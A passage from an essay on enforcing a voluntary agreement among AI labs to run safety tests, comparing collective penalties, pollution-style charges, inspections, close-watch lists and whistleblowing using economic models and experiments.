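Each lab adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three announcements, 8, 95 and 45, add up to 148, which is 48 on the circle, the correct total. A has seen only one share of B's figure, and because that share is a random number, A can't learn anything about the figure from it. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure the city's gender pay gap without disclosing their payrolls.

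More elaborate versions can calculate other things, including whether each lab's figure reaches 16, and reveal only the answers. Alternatively, a lab can prove on its own that it passed. After each test, the auditor digitally signs the record. The lab publishes a short code computed from all the records, which commits it to them without disclosing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that at least 16 of the records behind the code carry the auditor's signature. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing else, so nobody learns which tests the lab missed.

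These methods don't stop A from subtracting its own figure from the total, and they can't detect a false entry. If C enters 20 tests when it ran only 9, the labs will correctly add up a total that includes a false figure. An auditor's signature on each record would prevent this only if the auditor had been in the lab and seen the tests.

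## Responding when the total falls short and no one can be named

Suppose the trade body counts 88 of the 100 tests that the five labs owe, and every lab insists that it ran its full share. The labs can't tell who cheated, so any response has to apply to all of them. They could all abandon the practice for a time, all pay a penalty fixed in advance, or send inspectors into every lab. Any of these will deter cheating if it hurts the cheat enough. They differ mainly in how much they hurt the labs that complied.

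### Abandoning the practice

In Green and Porter's cartel model, firms can control only how much they produce, so they could not punish a suspected member without punishing everyone. They agree in advance on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm sticks to its restricted output. When the price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. As explained earlier, they do this even though they know that nobody cheated. No one has to enforce the punishment, because a firm that restricted its output while the others competed would earn less.

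The equivalent for the labs would be to stop testing for a while whenever ten or more tests went missing. Let g be what a lab gains by skipping five of its 20 tests. In the earlier calculation, the alarm went off in 2.8% of quarters when every lab complied and in 52% when one lab skipped five tests. Skipping them therefore raises the chance of punishment by 49 percentage points, and a penalty of size L deters the lab only if

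0.49 × L > g, which means L > 2.04g

The alarm still goes off in 2.8% of quarters when nobody cheats, so each lab expects to lose 0.028 × 2.04g, or about 0.058g, per quarter even if every lab complies. If g is $50 million, the five labs together waste nearly $58 million a year. Separate records for each lab would cut this loss by a factor of about 20, because a lab that skipped five tests would always reach the threshold of five misses. The penalty would then need to be only slightly more than g, and a lab that complied would reach the threshold in just 0.26% of quarters.

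| Alarm goes off at | Penalty each lab must face | Expected loss per lab per quarter when all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more misses in the total | 1.37g | 0.175g |
| 9 or more misses in the total | 1.56g | 0.098g |
| 10 or more misses in the total | 2.04g | 0.058g |
| 11 or more misses in the total | 3.05g | 0.035g |
| 12 or more misses in the total | 5.17g | 0.022g |
| 5 or more misses by one lab, and only that lab pays | 1.00g | 0.003g |

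An alarm on the total wastes less if it has a higher alarm level and a heavier penalty. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce on the general reason. An alarm that goes off more readily is worse at telling good behaviour from bad, and a milder penalty doesn't make up for that. But a rare and heavy penalty is risky when nobody is sure how often tests go missing by accident. If the true rate is 8% rather than 5%, each lab will lose about 0.5g a quarter with an alarm at twelve, even if no one cheats.

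These penalties also fail to deter small breaches. Suppose each skipped test saves a lab the same amount, 0.2g. Skipping one raises the chance of an alarm at ten only from 2.8% to 6.0%, so a penalty of 2.04g costs the lab about 0.065g on average, much less than it gains. Green and Porter's firms face the same problem, since what a firm earns by producing slightly more has to be offset by the extra risk of a price war. To deter a single skipped test, the labs would need a penalty of about 6.3g, and each would expect to waste 0.18g a quarter. (Separate records with a cut-off at five misses leave the same gap, which a charge for every missed test would close.)

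If a quarter in which everyone tests is worth g to each lab, a penalty of 2.04g means that all five must stop testing for just over two quarters. A cartel's price war benefits its customers, but if the labs stopped testing for six months because some machines had failed, their customers would be using untested models, and the punishment would do more harm than the breach.

Green and Porter report that a cartel does best if it restricts output slightly less than a monopolist would, because its members are then less tempted to cheat and need fewer price wars. The labs could similarly agree on 15 tests that all of them think worth running instead of 20 that some resent. That would make suspensions less frequent, but having every lab suspend a safety practice would still be a strange way to protect it.

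### Paying a penalty fixed in advance

A fine would hurt the labs without stopping anyone's tests. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explains why the money has to leave the group. Suppose five people share equally in what they produce together, and one more hour of work by any of them adds $100. The person who works that hour gets only $20, so they stop once $20 no longer seems worth another hour's effort, although the group would still gain from more work. No other way of dividing the output solves this for everyone, because each person would need to receive the full $100 that their extra hour adds, and there is only $100 to divide. Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme in which payments don't always add up to the output, for instance by keeping some of the money when output falls short.

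If the trade body fined each lab $100 million after a shortfall and then returned the pool in equal parts, no lab would lose anything. The trade body would therefore have to give the money to someone else, preferably not to a research programme that the labs would have funded anyway.

Holmstrom's solution assumes that the members don't mind risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that it does not generally hold when they do. The paper's "massacre" contract punishes every member but one when output is low, and it works in more situations than any other contract that keeps the money inside the group. For the labs, this would mean picking one of the five at random and giving it the other four's fines. One time in five, the money would go to the lab that had cheated, and I can't imagine a board of directors agreeing to that.

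Regulators of farm pollution have a similar problem. Fertiliser and pesticides wash off many fields into one stream, and an inspector can measure the stream but not what each farm added. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 1988, proposed charging every farm according to the pollution in the stream:

payment = t × (measured pollution − target) + k

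The regulator adds the fixed penalty k only when pollution is above the target. When pollution is below the target, the rest of the formula is negative, so the farm receives money. Segerson shows that the regulator can use t alone, k alone or both, as long as it sets them at the right level for each farm. Every farm pays the full charge for each extra unit of pollution, whoever caused it, so no farm can leave the cost to its neighbours.

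In the five-lab example, the number of missing tests takes the place of measured pollution, and the target is the five tests expected to go missing by accident. Deliberately skipping a test adds 0.95 to the expected total and saves the lab 0.2g, so t, the charge per missing test above the target, has to be about 0.21g. If 12 tests are missing, each lab pays 7 × 0.21g, or about 1.5g. If only three are missing, each receives about 0.4g. When every lab complies, the payments average zero, but in a typical quarter each lab gains or loses about 0.46g by luck. Unlike a fixed penalty at ten misses, this charge deters a lab from skipping even one test.

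The scheme is simple to run, because the regulator only has to measure the stream and farmers can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution. Setting the charge is harder. Segerson points out that the regulator must know what it costs each farm to pollute less, how much damage the pollution does, and how each farm affects the stream. A trade body would have to know g, which every lab would have reason to understate. Refunds can also become expensive, because every farm gets credit for the same improvement. A quarter with no missing tests would cost the trade body more than 5g.

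Segerson also notes that a farmer can avoid the charge only by giving up farming. A lab, however, could leave a voluntary accord and keep building models.

Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a mostly voluntary scheme in which the regulator lets polluters choose how to meet a target and imposes a charge on total pollution only if they miss it. Whether polluters are certain to choose the cheapest way of meeting the target depends on the charge's design and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. The same approach works if the threat is to cut their subsidies. Congress could similarly leave the testing agreement alone while the yearly average stayed above, say, 92 tests out of 100, and impose an automatic charge if it fell below. An earlier draft, *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003), lists other tools for regulators who can't observe individual emissions, including taxes on inputs and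 random fines. For AI labs, the obvious input to tax would be compute.

### Penalties that groups choose for themselves

In laboratory experiments, penalties on a whole group have worked when its members chose them beforehand. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, divided 316 people into groups of four for 50 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, players either kept 20 tokens or put them all into a common pot, and each contribution paid every member 10 tokens. Players saw the exact total, but their information about each person's choice was wrong 40% of the time. The published version is *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023).

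Some groups could punish individuals and others could only punish everyone. Players decided on punishment after seeing the results in 25 of these groups and committed to a decision before the round in the other 46. When players committed to a group penalty in advance, each said whether everyone should automatically lose 20 tokens if anyone held back, and the computer applied one randomly chosen player's answer. The table gives the share of players who contributed in the last ten rounds.

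| Who faced the penalty | Players decided afterwards | Players committed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28.7% | 49.7% |
| The whole group | 29.7% | 66.3% |

With no penalties, 34.1% contributed. A second calculation in the paper gives 62% for committed group penalties, still far above the others. Their advantage over committed individual penalties was only weakly significant.

A group penalty that players decide on afterwards fails for a reason Holmstrom had given. The round is already over, and a player who orders the penalty loses 20 tokens too. If the penalty is fixed in advance, a player who expects the other three to contribute would gain 10 tokens by holding back but lose 20, so contributing is better. A player who expects someone else to hold back does better by holding back too, because the penalty will apply anyway. The group can therefore settle on full cooperation or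 none. Where the penalty was in force, 94% contributed in the final round.

Groups that chose the penalty may have had more cooperative members, which limits what the comparison can show. The random draw helps because, among groups where the same number of players wanted the penalty, the computer applied it in some and not in others. When two of the four wanted it, 76% contributed with the penalty and 43% without. When three did, the figures were 92% and 56%. When only one did, the penalty brought a small gain in contributions and the group earned less, but both differences could be due to chance.

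The draw can't show what happens when an outsider imposes the penalty, since every player in this experiment had a say. Mengel and colleagues contrast their result with a 1997 experiment in which Nalbantian and Schotter paid everyone a high wage if the group's effort reached a target and a low wage if it didn't. Effort rose at first, but by the end it was no higher than in groups without the penalty. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a group penalty would work better if the labs wrote it themselves and voted to renew it.

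Nobody in the game failed to contribute by accident, but labs sometimes miss tests by accident. If each of the 100 tests has a 5% chance of going missing, at least one will be missing in 99.4% of quarters. The labs would therefore have to allow some misses, and Duell and colleagues point out that a more lenient target lets some members hold back without triggering the penalty.

### Acting on a guess

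Instead of punishing everyone, rivals might act on a rumour by leaking a story about the lab they suspect or by no longer cooperating with it. Experiments in which people had unreliable evidence suggest this would go badly.

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 people play a game in groups of four for ten rounds. Players saw one another's contributions, but in some groups what they saw was right only 90% or 50% of the time. Some could then pay to reduce another player's income. Players punished in 25.2% of cases when the evidence was right half the time and in 12.8% when it was perfect, although each punishment was milder when the evidence was worse. The researchers had expected players with worse evidence to punish less.

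When nobody could punish, players contributed 8.8 of their 20 tokens. Punishment based on perfect evidence raised this to 16.8. When the evidence was right only half the time, they contributed 11.3, and the difference from 8.8 could have been chance. The punishments also reduced their earnings to an average of 31.2 tokens a round, whereas contributing 8.8 without punishment would have earned them about 35.3. People who had given little usually gave more after being punished, but those who had given at least the average gave less.

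A small error rate can do damage too. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports an experiment with groups of three over 50 rounds, in which a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of appearing not to have done so. Net earnings averaged 22.0 points a round without punishment and 19.1 with the usual kind. A much harsher kind brought them to 23.5, about the same as no punishment, because the extra cooperation roughly offset the damage. The simplest comparison doesn't rule out chance for the fall from 22.0 to 19.1, but the paper's fuller analysis found that punishment lowered earnings.

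Putting punishment to a vote helps. In a later experiment, Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, put people in groups of five, the same number as the labs in the example. With the same 10% error, players earned 50.9 points a round when each could punish alone, 58.0 when three of the other four had to agree on a punishment, and 45.9 when one randomly chosen player decided for everyone. They would have earned 50 if nobody had contributed. Voting mostly stopped people from taking revenge on those who had punished them. Letting the same player do all the punishing would also end such revenge, but Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that it didn't raise cooperation.

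Players in all these experiments had at least some evidence about each person. The labs' total gives no evidence about any one lab, so a vote among the five could only reflect their prejudices, and the smallest or least popular lab would probably lose. A majority vote might still be useful for a decision that does no harm if it is wrong, such as which lab the inspectors should visit first.

### Letting a shortfall trigger inspections

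If a shortfall leads only to inspections, a false alarm takes up some of the labs' staff time but brings no penalty. The trade body can therefore use the more sensitive alarm, set at eight missing tests, which goes off 86% of the time when a lab skips five. If the inspectors can always tell a skipped test from an accident, the guilty lab must face a penalty of about 1.16g, and the other four face none.

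The same penalty deters smaller breaches, because any alarm will expose them, even one set off by another lab's accidents. A lab that skips one test faces a 23% chance of an alarm and an average loss of 0.26g, which is more than the 0.2g it saves. For breaches of more than five tests, the penalty would have to rise with the number skipped.

The labs could agree on a procedure like this:

1. On the day the trade body publishes a total with eight or more tests missing, every lab stops deleting test records, compute logs and internal messages about testing.
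2. For the next ten working days, any lab can clear itself. It shows the inspectors the raw answers, dated record and model fingerprint for each test it owed, and a report written at the time for any test it lost to an accident.
3. The inspectors then visit the remaining labs in random order, and they visit all of them even if they find a breach at the first.
4. A lab that the inspectors fault sees their findings privately and has five working days to reply.
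5. Before the next quarterly total, the trade body names any lab that broke the rule and says in general terms why the other tests went missing.

Freezing every lab's records at once matters because the last lab inspected would otherwise have weeks to alter its records. The inspectors visit the labs in random order because the total gives no reason to start with any particular one. If they stopped at the first lab they found cheating, they would visit three labs on average instead of five, but they could miss a second cheat. The trade body should choose the inspectors before any total falls short, from organisations that don't work for the labs they will visit. The inspectors would check the tests much as they would in an ordinary audit.

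Most labs would want to clear themselves. In the earlier example, A, B and C each ran all 20 tests, D ran 19 and E ran nine. The first three have nothing to hide, and D has only one accident to explain. Once those four have shown their figures, anyone who has seen them can subtract their combined 79 tests from the total of 88 and find that E ran nine, even if E refuses to cooperate. The rules could also count that refusal against E.

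The trade body also has to explain false alarms. If it says nothing after a bad quarter, conditional cooperators may assume that other labs have cut testing and then do the same, which would turn an accidental shortfall into a real decline.

The procedure has a serious weakness, because it responds only to tests that labs admit they missed. A lab that invents five results will report 20 out of 20 and trigger no alarm. The trade body would therefore have to keep inspecting two randomly chosen labs every quarter, even when there is no alarm. With a 40% chance of an inspection and an 87% chance that re-running six tests exposes the fraud, the overall chance of discovery would be about 35%. To deter fraud, the penalty for inventing five results would have to be at least 2.9g, well above the 1.16g for skipping them openly. If the penalties were equal, labs would have an incentive to invent results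 rather than admit they had skipped tests.

Cutting back on the random visits to save money would be a mistake. In Sousa's (2010) public goods experiment, the possibility of punishment didn't sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often escaped.

### Watching repeat offenders

A voluntary body may be unable to fine a large company as much as these figures require. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington analysed how a regulator could use two lists to get more compliance from small fines. Inspectors rarely visit firms on the ordinary list. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a second list, where inspections are much more frequent, and it can return only by passing them. That gives it a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

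Suppose the labs will accept a fine of at most 0.5g, which is too small to deter anyone on its own. If each quarter on the second list costs a lab 0.2g in staff time and delays, and the lab has to stay on it for four quarters, the total penalty is 1.3g, more than the 1.16g needed. Close watching would also give the inspectors somewhere to start after the next shortfall.

Harrington's approach has a known limit. Depending on the size of the fines and the frequency of inspections, a firm may do best to break the rules while it is on the ordinary list and follow them only while it is on the close-watch list. A frontier lab might accept a year of good behaviour in exchange for an early release. The trade body could respond by keeping a lab on close watch until it had completed the tests for its next major model.

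### Staff who know

An outsider can't work out from a total of 88 which lab fell short, but some of that lab's employees know. If 20 people at lab E knew it had skipped the tests, and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because people in one office share the same fears and loyalty to colleagues.

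A report from a member of staff would give the inspectors a reason to go to one lab first, which the total can't. The trade body shouldn't treat it as proof, because the person might be mistaken, have a grievance, or have a friend at a rival lab. But the inspectors could quickly check a specific claim, such as that nobody ran the biology tests on a particular model in March. Staff would need a way to contact the inspectors without going through their employer, which some of OpenAI's terms for its outside assessors make difficult.

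In a 2017 experiment by Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar, cited by Mengel and colleagues, workers who shared in the profits were more willing to report colleagues who shirked, and the group then worked harder. A group penalty might affect the labs similarly. The trade body could hold everyone's fines for a month and refund the others if evidence emerged of which lab was responsible. The four innocent labs would then have a reason to encourage anyone they knew at the fifth to come forward.

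Profit sharing might have the opposite effect inside the guilty lab. The workers in the experiment were protecting their own share of the profits, but an employee with stock in an AI company protects the value of that stock by keeping quiet. The trade body therefore has good reason to pay rewards out of the fines. California's protections for AI employees limit what a company can do to someone who speaks up, but they don't compensate that person if their shares lose value.

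### Whether labs would accept a penalty during a race

A penalty that deters cheating in an ordinary quarter may be far too small in a close race. If a lab expects a month's lead to be worth $2 billion, the group penalty in the five-lab example has to cost each lab, including those that complied, more than $4 billion.

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled such a race in a 2020 paper, *To Regulate or Not*. In each round, teams choose between safe development, which costs more, and unsafe development, which is faster but may end in a disaster in which the team loses everything it has earned. In some versions, others have some probability of detecting that a team has been unsafe, and a team that is caught loses its income for that round.

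A numerical example shows how much depends on the prize at the end. Suppose two teams share a market worth four units a round, safe development costs one unit a round, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast and takes 60% of the market. If both are safe, each earns one unit a round. A team that turns unsafe earns 2.4 if undetected and nothing if caught, so it earns less on average than by staying safe if the chance of detection is above 58%. An inspection scheme might achieve that detection rate.

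Now add a prize of 100 for the winner of a 20-round race. If both teams stay safe, each earns 20 along the way and expects half the prize, for a total of 70. A team that is unsafe and caught in every round earns nothing along the way but wins the prize of 100. Even certain discovery doesn't deter it unless the risk of disaster is above 30%. To deter it at a lower risk, the penalty has to reduce the team's chance of winning, which it doesn't do in this example.

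Delaying the guilty lab's next release would deter labs from skipping tests. A lab that skips two weeks of testing gains two weeks on its rivals, but with an 86% chance of discovery, a delay of about two and a half weeks would make it lose more time than it gains on average. A penalty measured in weeks also remains a deterrent as competition intensifies, because the time gained by skipping and the time lost to the delay become more valuable together. But competitors that agree to delay one another's products are restricting output, so the labs would probably need a statute to protect them from antitrust liability.

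The labs also might not carry out a penalty when the time came. After a shortfall, all five would be better off if they agreed to waive the fines that one time, and each of them knows that now. The players in the experiment couldn't change their minds, because a computer took the tokens. The nearest equivalent for the labs would be for each to pay a deposit to an outsider before the year began and lose it if the rules required. A lab would also have to lose its deposit if it left the agreement, since otherwise a lab about to win the race could leave without penalty. Even then, a lab that expected its next model to be worth more than the deposit could give up the money and release the model.
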